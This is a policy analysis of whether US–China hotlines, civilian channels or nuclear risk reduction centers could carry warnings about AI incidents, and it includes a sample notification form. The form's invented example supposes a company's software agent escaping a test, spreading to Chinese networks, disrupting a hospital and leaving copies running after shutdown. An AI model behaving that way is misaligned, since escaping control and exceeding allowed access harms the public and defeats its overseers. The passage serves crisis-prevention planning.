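### Which problems require a new channel?

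Several arguments for a separate channel are complaints about how the two governments run their existing links. The table lists the smallest change that would deal with each problem.

| Problem with existing links | Smallest change that would help | Does it require a separate channel? |
|---|---|---|
| A DTL call takes 48 hours to arrange | A rule that staff accept urgent messages at once | No |
| Operators know little about AI | Technical experts on call at both ends | No |
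| The two sides have no shared definitions or formats | A written agreement on AI incidents | No |
| Technical staff do not know each other | Regular meetings or routine exchanges | No, though a standing dialogue would help |
| A call from a leader or a military can cause alarm by itself | Contact between civilian technical officials | Yes, unless a suitable civilian link exists |
| Beijing suspends military contact during disputes | A civilian agency as owner | Probably |

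The DTL's notice period is only part of the speed problem. It is a matter of procedure, and the two ministries could abolish it quickly. But a new AI line that delivers messages sooner won't produce faster answers if the person who picks up has to wait for instructions from the top, as Freeman and McFarland say Chinese officials do now.

The CAC has technical staff and is close to the political leadership, and Elmgren and Koh think it could pass notifications to experts without first sending them up the political chain. This is perhaps their best argument for a new channel, because a defense ministry could not easily do the same. The argument depends on whether the leadership would authorize CAC officials in advance to receive a warning, ask technical questions and share basic facts. The same authority would also improve the DTL. A new channel would mainly give the two governments an occasion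 to negotiate that authority, on a technical subject where Beijing might be more willing to grant it.

Opening a new line would not produce the experts needed to staff it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government yet has an institutional structure that combines the ability to evaluate models, authority over national security and diplomatic coordination. If the United States opened an AI channel without fixing this, its duty officer would still have to find someone at CAISI to explain the incident and someone else with the authority to decide what to tell Beijing. The same experts could support an existing line. A separate channel would have a modest advantage because an agency would have to assign people to answer it, whereas on an existing military line, AI could easily become a minor duty for officers who deal mostly with ships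 and aircraft.

Shared definitions and message formats require an agreement, which can apply to any line. The 1971 accidents agreement provided these for nuclear weapons without a new hotline. Governments would probably find it easier to write formats for a channel that carries only one kind of traffic, but they would still need most of the same definitions if defense ministries kept handling military incidents themselves.

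Keeping a link working when the two militaries are not talking is the main problem that only a different owner could solve. A civilian agency might manage this, and the presidents' offices are too high a level for routine technical messages. This is a reason to move AI incidents away from military links, although the two governments could also use a civilian link they already have. There is little evidence that civilian contact would hold up. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, China raised AI as an area for cooperation, but CNAS notes that no further discussions had taken place by the following May. The two governments had not established any regular contact that could be suspended.

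A separate channel could suffer the same neglect. Serious AI incidents that both governments want to discuss may be rare, and staff who wait months for a message lose practice or move to other work. Elmgren and Koh's routine exchanges are meant to prevent this, but because the channel is voluntary, either side could let them lapse. An existing line has some protection against neglect if people use it for other matters.

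Neither option gives the recipient a reason to believe the message, because a government that had ordered an attack could call it a malfunction over either line. Stokes and Remler expect regular discussion of AI weapons to help each side distinguish accidents from intended uses. The reviews that Godek and Elmgren propose would let officials compare an early explanation with what investigators found later. A government that expected such a review would have more reason to be accurate in its first message, at least if it hoped to use the line again.

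Governments could also combine the two options, because a link consists of equipment, people and procedures, and they can replace one without the others. They could give AI incidents their own contacts and message format but send the messages over equipment that duty officers already monitor. This would be a separate AI channel in most respects but would not require a new communications system.

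## Can military hotlines carry AI incidents?

Sending AI warnings over equipment that duty officers already monitor helps only if the other side picks up. The Defense Telephone Link (DTL) has a poor record in emergencies, partly because of its written rules but more because of how the Chinese leadership handles crises.

### How a call is set up

According to Patterson's *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries*, the Pentagon announced on February 29, 2008, that it had formally agreed with China to open the Defense Telephone Link (DTL), after years of talks and a push from President George W. Bush. Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the first call that April. He spoke briefly with the Chinese defense minister, Liang Guanglie, and congratulated him on his recent promotion, according to *Gates Tests Phone Connection with China* (2008). Morris and Marcrum wrote in *Another "Hotline" with China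 Isn't the Answer* (2022) that the two sides used the DTL regularly, but only for routine communication.

The two ministries agreed that a call starts with a written proposal. The ministry requesting the call names its caller and the official it hopes to reach, gives the reason, chooses voice, video or an unsecured line, and offers a date and time with an alternative. It should send the proposal 48 hours before the call, and the other ministry should accept or decline in writing within 24 hours. The arrangement is voluntary, and officials from both sides review all proposed calls once a year.

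Those terms apply to ordinary calls. In a crisis, either side may request a call without advance notice, and if the official it wants is unavailable, the two sides can agree on someone else, including someone of lower rank. The 48 hours that Elmgren and Koh cite is therefore less of a barrier than it sounds. The written terms are also looser than China Brief's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines* suggests. That paper, published in 2024 by the Jamestown Foundation, a US think tank, treats the 48-hour window as binding even in emergencies. But the terms set no shorter deadline for answering in a crisis, so a ministry could take a full day to reply to a call about a runaway drone swarm without breaking them.

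Getting approval probably takes longer than giving notice. China Brief reports that Chinese officials need bureaucratic approval at each stage of a call: the request, the agreement to talk, the scheduling and the conversation. Morris, a RAND analyst, and Marcrum, a US Army colonel, add that senior officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) must have their talking points vetted by civilian Communist Party leaders before speaking to a foreign military during a crisis. Even the defense minister has little room to decide. In 2024 the minister, Dong Jun, did not sit on the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, so an American defense secretary who called him would have reached an officer whose role was mainly diplomatic.

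The American side also has delays, although more people down its chain of command can make decisions in real time. Morris and Marcrum describe a small National Security Council staff that would have to coordinate the Pentagon, the State Department, the Indo-Pacific Command and the embassy in Beijing. An AI incident could add CAISI and a private company to that list.

These procedures suit a conversation that both sides want and have time to prepare. Staff can settle the subject in advance, and Chinese officers can get approval for what they will say. But early in an AI incident, the caller may not understand the problem well enough to fill in the "reason for the call", and the facts may change while the request awaits approval.

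### The record in six crises

Most of the history in the table comes from Freeman and McFarland. Three of the six attempts did not involve the DTL, and two of those took place before it existed.

| Event | Link tried | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1999: US aircraft bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake | A call from President Bill Clinton to President Jiang Zemin | Jiang refused the call for several days, and China suspended military contacts |
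| 2001: a US Navy surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collide near Hainan | A call from the US ambassador to the Chinese foreign ministry | The ministry took 12 hours to answer |
| 2016: a Chinese vessel seizes a US underwater drone | Radio messages to the Chinese vessel; apparently not the DTL | The crew acknowledged the messages, then ignored them |
| 2020: Beijing fears a US attack before the presidential election | The DTL, used by General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Milley reached his counterpart and reassured him |
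| 2022: House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visits Taiwan | Attempts by Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and by Milley to reach their counterparts | Neither got through |
| 2023: US forces shoot down a Chinese balloon | The DTL, used by Austin | Defense Minister Wei Fenghe refused the call |

Accounts of the silence after the Hainan collision differ. Morris and Marcrum put it at 24 hours and note that neither president used the hotline between their offices. John Keefe, who worked at the US embassy at the time, called it "the day of phone calls not returned".

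The balloon is perhaps the closest of these cases to an AI incident. China described it as a civilian craft that the wind had blown off course. If that was true, China had an uncrewed craft somewhere it was never meant to be, and every reason to explain this quickly. Washington had understood the DTL to be for such accidents. But after the shootdown, Wei declined to talk, even though the equipment worked and the US request reached China. His ministry said that the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere".

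The 2020 call succeeded in unusual conditions. Nothing had happened yet, and the fear had grown slowly enough for other people to pass it on. Freeman and McFarland partly credit "Track 2" contacts, unofficial talks among scholars and retired officials, which carried Chinese worries to the Pentagon. Milley therefore knew what to say before he called. In that respect, the call resembled the planned conversations that the DTL procedure handles well.

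Freeman and McFarland think Beijing welcomed the call because it believed US military action might be imminent. China Brief argues more generally that Chinese leaders answer when they fear escalation, and that an unanswered call means they see no immediate danger. This rule fits the cases reasonably well, but there are few of them, and outsiders have to infer what the leaders feared from whether they answered.

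If the rule is right, Chinese officials would take an American call about an AI danger only if they were already worried. A warning about a danger they had not noticed, such as a model spreading through Chinese servers, would therefore go unanswered.

### "Seatbelts for speeders"

American officials see hotlines as a way to limit risk, because a quick explanation can keep a collision from looking like an attack. Caspar Weinberger, President Reagan's defense secretary, called the line to Moscow "invaluable in major crises" in 1983. In November 2025, Pete Hegseth announced that the United States and China would set up military channels to "deconflict and de-escalate". Freeman and McFarland compare the announcement to a ritual, because American officials have pursued such channels since the Clinton administration with little practical effect.

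Many Chinese strategists think hotlines encourage risky military behavior. The United States flies surveillance missions near the Chinese coast and sends warships through waters that China claims. In their view, if a phone call can keep a collision from escalating, those missions become less risky for Washington, and it may send more of them or bring them closer. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, quoted in China Brief, says that Chinese leaders fear effective hotlines could "embolden perceived American military provocations".

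On this view, it can make sense to leave the phone unanswered. Wang Xue of Nanjing University writes that China refuses and delays calls to show resolve and exert pressure. A 2020 PLA text on military strategy, which Morris and Marcrum quote, advises officers to share some information in a crisis while concealing their intentions, and to plan the timing of each release. Hu Bo of Peking University offers a more defensive reason, arguing that China, as the weaker military power, cannot safely be as open as the United States.

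The DTL provides little evidence for either side. An American plane on an intelligence mission collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001, seven years before the line opened, so the United States took that risk without a military hotline. But the DTL has also helped in too few crises to give the American view much support. Some Chinese experts do favor hotlines. Hu Bo himself supports one between the two countries' regional commanders, and another Chinese scholar, Liu Mei, has called for one between their coast guards.

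Autonomous craft could make the Chinese objection stronger. A US drone might fly closer to a Chinese base than any pilot would dare, and Washington could call to say that the software had failed. Beijing would have no way to check, and could see a line for such explanations as a license for more drone flights. The objection is much weaker for a warning about stolen model weights, because sending one gives American forces no extra freedom near the Chinese coast.

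### Would a civilian channel do better?

Elmgren and Koh expect civilian agencies to be less exposed than the military when relations worsen. The record only partly supports this, because "failure" can mean either a slow answer or suspended contact.

Beijing also delayed on civilian links, when Clinton called the Chinese president in 1999 and when the American ambassador was waiting for Chinese diplomats in 2001, so military control of a hotline cannot explain the slow answers. Freeman and McFarland explain that the Chinese system moves information down more easily than up, and that junior officials who deal directly with a foreign government risk accusations of foreign influence. An official at the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) would face that risk as much as a colonel would. A civilian AI channel would therefore face the same delays unless the leadership authorized its staff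 in advance to talk.

China's hotlines with India suggest that Beijing can grant such authority, even to soldiers. At least six connect the two armies along their disputed border, and battalion and brigade commanders can use them immediately during a confrontation, according to China Brief, which considers them the only Chinese hotlines that work that quickly. They are improvised arrangements between troops stationed near each other, and neither capital has to treat a call as a political event. Beijing has chosen not to let the PLA communicate this quickly with the United States.

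A hotline under civilian control might be less likely to be suspended, since China often cuts military contacts to show displeasure. But China also suspends other kinds of contact. In 2014 it withdrew from a joint working group on cybersecurity after the United States indicted Chinese hackers with alleged ties to the PLA. China could easily suspend an AI channel too, because the theft of model weights or an AI-driven cyberattack may also lead to an indictment.

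An older example is more encouraging. In the 1950s, when President Eisenhower threatened China with nuclear weapons several times, the two governments began regular talks even though neither recognized the other. They quietly continued the talks until Henry Kissinger went to China in 1971. Freeman and McFarland concede that the meetings may have been little more than "structured shouting matches", but say the talks are credited with lowering the risk of conflict at several decisive moments. Their low profile may have protected them as much as their civilian character did, and a dialogue that two presidents announce at a summit lacks that protection.

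The slow answers seem to come from Chinese crisis practice, and moving the hotline to a civilian agency would not fix them by itself. The move might keep the line open during a military dispute, and it would free the Chinese side from some of the PLA's secrecy.

New equipment would not solve these problems either, since the network was not at fault when Wei declined Austin's call. The Institute for Security and Technology has proposed CATALINK, a shared link that would let the leaders of several nuclear-armed states exchange short, secure messages even if ordinary networks had failed. Having several members would be useful if an incident spread beyond two countries, as stolen model weights might. Freeman and McFarland also relay Ruhl's argument that text messages would be easier to protect against wartime damage than voice calls.

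### Drones, ships and aircraft

Military links work best when a machine belonging to one armed force has a problem near the other. Only the US Navy would know where Ruhl's stray American craft was last seen, whether it carried weapons, and what its software would do without instructions. A naval officer could give a Chinese counterpart those facts and ask for ships to keep clear. A State Department official would first have to get them from the navy.

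The best counterpart would be someone who commands forces in the area. In September 2024, Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of US Indo-Pacific Command, spoke with General Wu Yanan, who commanded the PLA's Southern Theater. China Brief called the conversation a positive step but found no precedent in Chinese practice for a standing hotline at that level. Hu Bo argues that frontline units can already reach each other in an emergency under international rules and bilateral agreements. Those arrangements work when there is a crew, but an uncrewed boat has no one aboard to answer the radio, and its operators may have lost contact with it too.

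The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with a similar problem among crewed ships in the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. Their warships had been shadowing and sometimes colliding with each other. The two navies agreed to keep a safe distance, signal their maneuvers, and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other's ships. They reported collisions through naval attachés and met every year to review incidents, so that officers could settle most of them without involving their leaders.

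The National Security Commission on AI, an independent body that Congress created in 2018, proposed an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement on this model. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre developed the idea in a 2021 paper for the Center for a New American Security. Their version would focus on military systems at sea and in the air. It is meant to make an autonomous system less likely to escalate a confrontation by accident, and to reduce doubt about whether a human intended what the system did.

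Rules of this kind could suit machines better than people in one respect, because working software keeps an agreed distance every time, while a captain may be tempted to show off. But broken software may ignore the rules, and the other side most needs an explanation when that happens. The agreement would therefore need a quick way to report a malfunction. Naval attachés were adequate for reviewing a collision afterwards, but would be too slow while a craft was still moving. The two militaries' planned memorandum, the subject of Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026), would be a natural place for such a procedure.

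An agreement would also have to settle questions that did not arise with crewed warships. One is whether a navy may pick up a drone that appears to be lost. When a Chinese vessel took an American underwater drone in 2016, there was no crew aboard to resist, and seizing it carried little risk of casualties. Another question is how much each side should reveal about how its craft behave, because an opponent who knows that a boat always gives way can push it off course.

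The deeper obstacle is political. Zhou Bo's support for the 1972 model shows that the idea has some appeal in the PLA, but Freeman and McFarland report that Beijing tends to see codes of conduct as legitimizing the American operations it wants to stop. For example, a rule on how the US flies drones near Hainan would imply that it is allowed to fly them there.

### The Chinese ship in the Middle East

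In the spring of 2026, a Chinese ship was nearly boarded after a chatbot misidentified its cargo. The incident is the closest thing to a real test of military links in an AI incident. Biddle (2026) covered it for The Intercept in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, and complained that people who fear rogue AI had paid little attention to a case in which a model under direct human supervision almost led the United States into war.

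Biddle's account and the other reports all rest on a single CNN investigation, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP published in the Straits Times, attributes everything to CNN and its four anonymous sources, as does *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). The Pentagon and the Pacific branch of Special Operations Command did not respond to CNN's questions, and US Central Command did not immediately respond to AFP's. The core of the story is plausible and detailed, but no government has publicly confirmed it.

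One of CNN's sources said that the episode "almost started a war", but that is one person's judgment of what might have followed. Biddle goes much further and suggests that it could have led to human extinction. How the error got so far is clearer. Schuler notes that the report's familiar format apparently made the chatbot's finding look like conventional intelligence work. CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

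Neither Schuler nor AFP mentions any call or message to China, and officials seem to have stopped the operation by checking the intelligence again. A hotline would probably not have helped before that point. Officers had no reason to doubt the report, and warning Beijing would have revealed the planned boarding. They could have asked China about the cargo but would hardly have trusted the answer.

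Chinese analysts saw a need for some kind of mechanism. In *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, published in the state-run *Global Times*, Feng (2026) quotes Shen Yi of Fudan University, who wants the two countries to prevent technological failures from growing into security crises. Shen says this would not require them to share algorithms or military models. A notification channel fits that description well. Shen's suggestion is notable because a state newspaper carried it when the fault was American.

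If the boarding had gone ahead, Paparo's contact with the Southern Theater would have been little help because the ship was in the Middle East. The call to Beijing would have gone over the DTL or the presidential line. The closest precedent is the Belgrade embassy bombing, when the United States also used force because of mistaken intelligence. It took Clinton several days to get Jiang on the phone.

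## Can nuclear risk reduction centers take on AI?

A nuclear risk reduction center (NRRC) can deliver a message even when a leader refuses to take a phone call, because a duty officer receives it in writing and passes it on. The American and Russian centers have also taken on new subjects several times since they opened in 1988, so their record is the best available evidence on whether an existing link can cover AI.

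### How a notification travels

Another agency normally drafts a message from Washington and sends it to the center. A watch officer proofreads the draft and checks that it follows the right format and the terms of the treaty. Other staff then review it, and the center transmits it in English within the time the agency or the treaty allows.

The State Department's *NRRC Watch Center* describes how watch officers handle messages from Moscow, which arrive in Russian. An officer translates them, the most urgent first, and distributes them to the agencies that deal with arms control. If a message can't wait for a written translation, the officer telephones military and intelligence agencies. The watch officers work in three eight-hour shifts, with a Russian speaker always on duty.

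Each type of notice has an agreed format with a fixed layout and standard wording. The format reminds the drafter what to include and makes translation easy enough that a computer can sometimes do it. It also removes the need for political approval from higher up for each exchange, and Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, therefore describe the notices as in essence "preauthorized". Chinese officials do need such approval to communicate on the Defense Telephone Link (DTL).

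Staff at the two centers also exchange test messages every two hours. The American center has two backup sites, and its lines to Russia run over both satellites and undersea cables (Hammer, 2023, *Inside the Little-Known U.S. Arms Control Center in Daily Contact With Russia*).

The system can carry a message that nobody planned for. On September 11, 2001, the United States put its forces on high alert and wanted to reassure Moscow. The attack on the Pentagon had cut the usual military link, so Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage sent a short message through the NRRC that gave the new alert level and added, "This is not directed at Russia". A government whose autonomous weapon had malfunctioned would want to send a similar assurance.

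Gottemoeller and Zhukov contrast this with a 1995 incident in which Norwegian scientists told the Russian foreign ministry that they were about to launch a research rocket. For reasons still unknown, the notice never reached the defense ministry. When Russian radar operators saw the rocket, President Boris Yeltsin put strategic forces on high alert, and for several minutes he and the top commanders considered activating the briefcases used to order a nuclear strike. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think it fair to assume that a notice sent through the Russian NRRC would have reached the right people. An AI warning could also fail to reach them if it went to a ministry whose staff did not know who needed it.

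### What traffic remains

The American center exchanged 1,800 messages with the Soviet Union in its first year. By 2022 it was handling about 5,000 notifications a year, to and from all its partners. About two-fifths of them concerned New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons. Of these, Russia sent 891 in 2022 and the United States sent 1,182.

Russia suspended New START in February 2023. The United States kept sending its own notices until June, hoping that Russia would resume. By December, officials told Hammer that Russian notifications would probably fall below a tenth of their 2019 level. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026 (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*).

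The remaining messages are mainly advance notices of ballistic missile launches and major strategic exercises, along with the test messages. In June 2026, Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said that the understandings on launches and exercises still held and that the hotlines worked, according to the Russian news site Life.ru, in *Горячие линии работают* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), updated on November 19, also reports that Russian officials remain committed to launch notices and nuclear crisis communication. Neither source gives a count of messages since the treaty expired, but Russia has probably sent few.

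The link has therefore lasted through the war in Ukraine and the end of the treaty that generated most of its Russian traffic. This suggests that a channel can keep working with little to send, as long as people keep testing it, which matters for AI because serious incidents may be rare. But test messages only show that the line works and someone is monitoring it, and they give staff no practice in dealing with a runaway model.

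### The 1971 agreement: deciding what to report

The Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971 came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, the first US–Soviet negotiations to limit strategic nuclear weapons. One working group considered what the two governments should tell each other after a nuclear incident, while another looked for ways to improve the hotline. According to the State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, the two sides signed both resulting agreements on September 30.

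The accidents agreement sets out four situations:

- **A weapon is out of control.** Each side must immediately report an accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. The weapon's owner must also try to make it harmless.
- **Something disturbs the warning systems.** Each side must immediately report unidentified objects that its missile warning systems detect, and any signs of interference with those systems or their communications, if the event could create the same risk.
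- **A missile launch is planned.** Each side must give advance notice if the missile will leave its territory in the direction of the other.
- **Another nuclear incident is unexplained.** Each side must act in a way that reduces the chance of misinterpretation, and may send information or ask for it.

Urgent messages go mainly over the hotline. For anything else, the two governments can use whatever channel they like.

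An AI agreement could borrow several features of this text. The duty to report applies to "unexplained" incidents, so a government does not have to find the cause before reporting. This would help with AI because investigators may need days to establish whether a model, a person or an ordinary software fault was responsible. The duty also falls on whichever side notices the problem. If the Soviet Union had found signs of interference with its radar, it would have had to report them, even if the interference came from elsewhere. A similar AI agreement would require China to report an American model it found on its own servers.

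The agreement lets each government judge what "could create a risk" of nuclear war, much as Bessent's national security threshold would. But it also names certain situations, which makes it harder for a government to claim that a stray warhead was a domestic matter.

The old agreement between Washington and Moscow already covers one AI danger. The American and Chinese experts whom Baptista and Chen interviewed warn that an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network and leave a government minutes to decide whether it was under attack. If the interference reached missile warning systems or their communications, the agreement would require Washington and Moscow to notify each other, whether a person or an AI system caused it. The United States and China have no comparable agreement.

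A reporting duty can also move to a different line, as the launch notices later did. When Washington and Moscow set up the NRRCs in 1987, they agreed to send the notices required by the 1971 agreement through the new centers, and they did not have to renegotiate what counted as a launch toward the other side. Washington and Beijing could agree now on which AI incidents to report, send the first warnings over an existing line, and switch to a better one later.

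### The 2013 arrangement: adding cyber incidents

The centers began with a narrower role than Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had wanted. In the early 1980s, the senators sought offices that would help manage crises, including nuclear terrorism, and host discussions of nuclear doctrine. According to CIA reports that Gottemoeller and Zhukov cite, the American negotiators proposed several roles, but the Soviet side insisted on limiting the centers to nuclear matters. The State Department's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* notes that the two governments did not intend the centers to manage crises.

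The 1987 agreement lets the two sides change the list of notifications whenever they reach a relevant new agreement. Either side may also send other messages as a gesture of goodwill, so the United States could warn Russia of an AI incident through the NRRC today without a new agreement. By 1997, the American center was also handling notices about conventional forces and chemical weapons. Gottemoeller and Zhukov say this expansion was possible because the original role was narrow. If they are right, an AI channel might do better to start with two or three kinds of incident than with a broad mandate.

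Cyber incidents followed in June 2013, when Presidents Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin announced three measures. The White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security* describes them:

| Measure | Who used it | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| Contact between the two countries' CERTs | Technical staff | Regular exchange of data about malware that seemed to come from the other country |
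| Messages through the NRRCs | Watch officers, for the responsible agencies | Formal inquiries about cyber incidents "of national concern" |
| A new secure voice line | The White House cybersecurity coordinator and the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council | Direct management of a crisis |

Even the new voice line was partly an extension, because engineers were to build it into the two governments' existing hotline system. A joint working group was to assess new threats and propose further measures. It first met in Washington that November, according to the White House's *Joint Statement on the Inaugural Meeting*.

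The arrangement let technicians, duty officers and senior officials each reach someone at their own level. A similar division would work well for AI. Specialists could trade data about a suspicious model for weeks without alarming anyone, and a senior official could still call if the model got into a power grid.

However, the public description of the 2013 arrangement is less specific than the 1971 agreement about what to report. It gives no examples of an incident "of national concern". It also describes the NRRC messages as inquiries, which a government would send when it suspected the other side. A government that had caused an accident had no stated duty to report it.

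### What happened in October 2016

The United States first used the cyber arrangement on October 31, 2016, eight days before its presidential election. Russian hackers had broken into the Democratic Party's computers, and someone had been scanning state election systems. CyberScoop reported that the message went over the NRRC link. It used a template designed for crisis communication, according to a *Washington Post* column by David Ignatius quoted by Voice of America.

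The United States had already warned Russia before it sent the NRRC message. The Senate Intelligence Committee, which investigated the government's response, found that Obama had confronted Putin in person at a summit in China on September 5. American officials considered their warning delivered at that point. On October 7, US agencies publicly blamed Russia, and National Security Advisor Susan Rice gave the Russian ambassador a written message for Putin. Rice saw the NRRC message as a response to Russia's frequent complaint that Washington was not using the standard channels, not as an escalation.

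In a sterner part of the text, the United States told Russia that international law, "including the law for armed conflict, applies to actions in cyberspace," and that it would hold Russia to those standards, according to NBC Philadelphia. A senior intelligence official still complained to NBC News that the message was "muddled", with no clear line or consequences, as quoted by the blog emptywheel (2016).

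The committee counted eight messages, four from each side, and only three had any substance. The United States followed its first message with more technical information about the hacking. Russia denied any connection and said it had been a victim of some of the same activity.

The link worked as a channel, since both sides used it and the Americans passed on technical evidence, but whether it changed what Russia did is much less clear. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told Congress in November that the activity "seemed to have curtailed". But Obama's warning in person, the public accusation and the letter to Putin had all come earlier, and any of them could have had that effect. Rice thought deterrence had worked to some extent but admitted that nobody could be completely sure.

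The episode is also an imperfect guide to AI accidents. Washington was accusing Moscow of a deliberate act, so Moscow had strong reason to deny it. A government that reported losing control of its own AI model would be admitting a problem, and the recipient would have more use for the technical details and less reason to dispute the report.

Cyber messages stayed rare after the two governments added cyber incidents to the link. The center's records for 2017 to 2022, which Gottemoeller and Zhukov published, contain only 26 among roughly 33,000 notifications, and those 26 include messages to European partners as well as Russia. Adding cyber incidents was easy, but the two governments had little they wanted to tell each other about them. An AI agreement could also go largely unused unless it named the events to report, as the 1971 agreement did.

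### A sample AI notification

An AI notice in NRRC style would consist of short numbered fields, with a fixed list of choices wherever possible. In the invented example below, a software agent belonging to an American company has escaped from a test and reached computers in China.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Message number and type | AI-001, first notice (other choices: update, inquiry, reply, closing notice) |
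| 2. Urgency | Immediate: telephone the responsible agency before translating |
| 3. Time of detection and time of sending | 02:10 and 05:40, Greenwich time |
| 4. Kind of incident | Loss of control (other choices: military malfunction, AI-driven cyberattack, theft of model weights, unknown) |
| 5. System involved | Civilian software agent, developed in the United States |
| 6. Places affected | Two US data centers; at least three networks in China |
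| 7. Government role | The US government did not order or approve this activity |
| 8. Harm so far, and harm possible | Disruption at one hospital; other hospitals at risk |
| 9. Present state | Continuing; the developer has shut down the original, but copies may be running |
| 10. Confidence and gaps | Moderate confidence in fields 4 to 6; cause unknown |
| 11. Technical attachments | Network addresses and file signatures of known copies |
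| 12. Request | Acknowledge receipt; check the listed networks |
| 13. Next message | Within six hours, even if nothing has changed |
| 14. Expert contact | Name and telephone number of a technical specialist on duty |

Officials could fill in most of this quickly because "unknown" is an acceptable answer. If they had to explain the cause before sending anything, the first notice might take days. Field 13 is meant to prevent a government from sending one alarming message and then going silent while the other side wonders what is happening.

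Field 12 asks first for a simple acknowledgment, which is probably the most that Washington could expect from Beijing in the first hour.

Field 7 would be the most valuable, but the recipient could not check it. It serves the same purpose as the assurance to Moscow on September 11. The technical attachments might help a little, since China's specialists could look for the copies and see whether they behaved as the notice described. That would support the notice's account of what the agent was doing, but not its claim about who had ordered it.

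A country could use the same form to make an inquiry. If Chinese engineers found the agent first, they could fill in the places affected and the harm, mark the government role as unknown, and ask the United States to complete the rest. Both the 1971 agreement and the 2013 arrangement allow for such questions.

A watch officer could check and send the form without understanding the model, but somebody else would have to draft the form. The NRRC relies on other agencies for its drafts, and for a missile launch the armed forces already know the time and place. In the example, three and a half hours pass between detection and sending, and the company might easily have used most of that time deciding whether to call the government.

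### Information that companies hold

Just before the November summit in Shenzhen, Sara Al-Sayed of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, examined the NRRC as a model for AI. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, sees merit in a tool that lets adversaries explain actions that might otherwise start a nuclear war. AI agents might hack into an adversary's critical infrastructure, partly because a laboratory had been careless. They might also reach military networks that are entangled with nuclear command systems. Al-Sayed notes that the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review suggests the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to some non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects. These could include cyberattacks, so an early explanation would be very valuable.

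Al-Sayed also expects the short, formatted messages to be useful before anyone sends one. To agree on a form, governments would have to think about technical, procedural and organizational questions, and that work could lead to wider rules for AI. For example, to agree on field 4 of the sample form, two governments would have to decide which incidents mattered, and for field 14 they would have to find an expert who would answer at night.

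Al-Sayed finds that the NRRC is limited mainly because states designed it to report on what states do. A government that launches a missile produces the information about the launch, understands it and sends it. Private companies hold the information about frontier AI. US regulation is light, and the US government mostly encourages companies to share their models with it voluntarily. Some of the recent hacking incidents became known only because the companies reported them.

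Al-Sayed also worries about accountability. If two governments treat an escaped agent as a matter between states, attention may shift away from the developer whose poor security let it escape. This concern has some basis in the NRRC's rules, which keep messages between the centers confidential unless both sides agree otherwise. Beijing could know about a serious failure at a company while the American public did not. Governments could reduce this problem by requiring a separate public report after the emergency, though companies and security agencies would probably resist.

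Given these limits, Al-Sayed concludes that an NRRC for AI would be "pointless" without state regulation of AI companies and ways to hold them accountable. Al-Sayed also calls for cooperation among many governments and companies, including help for those with less expertise. The article recommends a wider debate about AI's role in nuclear proliferation and military escalation, the language of an "AI race", and the consequences of enormous spending on AI.

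"Pointless" is too strong. The armed forces know when their own drone has failed without a company telling them, and a government can report what it sees on its own networks, as the United States did in 2016. State laws such as California's SB 53 already require some reports from developers. But the criticism is persuasive where a separate AI channel would matter most, such as when a civilian model escapes or someone steals model weights. In those cases, Washington can send the first notice only after a company reports the incident.

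### China has no center to connect to

No US–China NRRC link is publicly known. The State Department's 2020 page *Nuclear Risk Reduction Center* lists the American center's working languages as English, Russian, German, French, Spanish and Italian. It names Russia, Ukraine, Belarus, Kazakhstan and the members of a European security organization as partners. At the end of 2023, Hammer described a line to Beijing as something experts hoped for. The United States has since proposed launch notices and crisis communication among the five recognized nuclear powers, which include China, but the Congressional Research Service reports that the proposals have not gained consensus. China reportedly gave the United States little warning when it tested a submarine-launched missile on July 6, 2026.

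China has experience exchanging notices of this kind. It has a launch notification agreement with Russia, and under border agreements from 1996 and 1997 it exchanges military data with Russia and three Central Asian states. Russia uses its NRRC for the border agreements. Gottemoeller and Zhukov could not establish whether China has a comparable office, and they expect Beijing would need some convincing to set one up. They describe the Chinese government as unaccustomed to routine communication without constant supervision from above.

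They also see an opportunity in China's stated preference for preventing crises over controlling them, since an NRRC is mostly a tool for prevention. Most of its notices describe plans and routine events, and few are excuses for an encounter that has already gone wrong, so it might attract less of the Chinese suspicion that hotlines encourage risky American behavior. An AI channel would get the same benefit only if it also carried routine messages.

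To copy the NRRC for AI, China would need a new office with round-the-clock staff, authority to receive messages, and a way to pass them on. The two governments would need a secure connection and agreed formats. The United States already has a watch floor, written procedures and backup sites, but it would have to add Chinese speakers and arrange for an agency to draft the notices. The American center has experimented with machine translation in case it takes on more languages than it can staff.

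The distinction between a separate AI channel and an existing link is less clear here than with the DTL, because a new line between a Chinese AI office and the American NRRC would extend an existing center in Washington but require a new institution in Beijing. The two countries could mainly reuse the method, which they could equally apply to a channel between civilian AI agencies.

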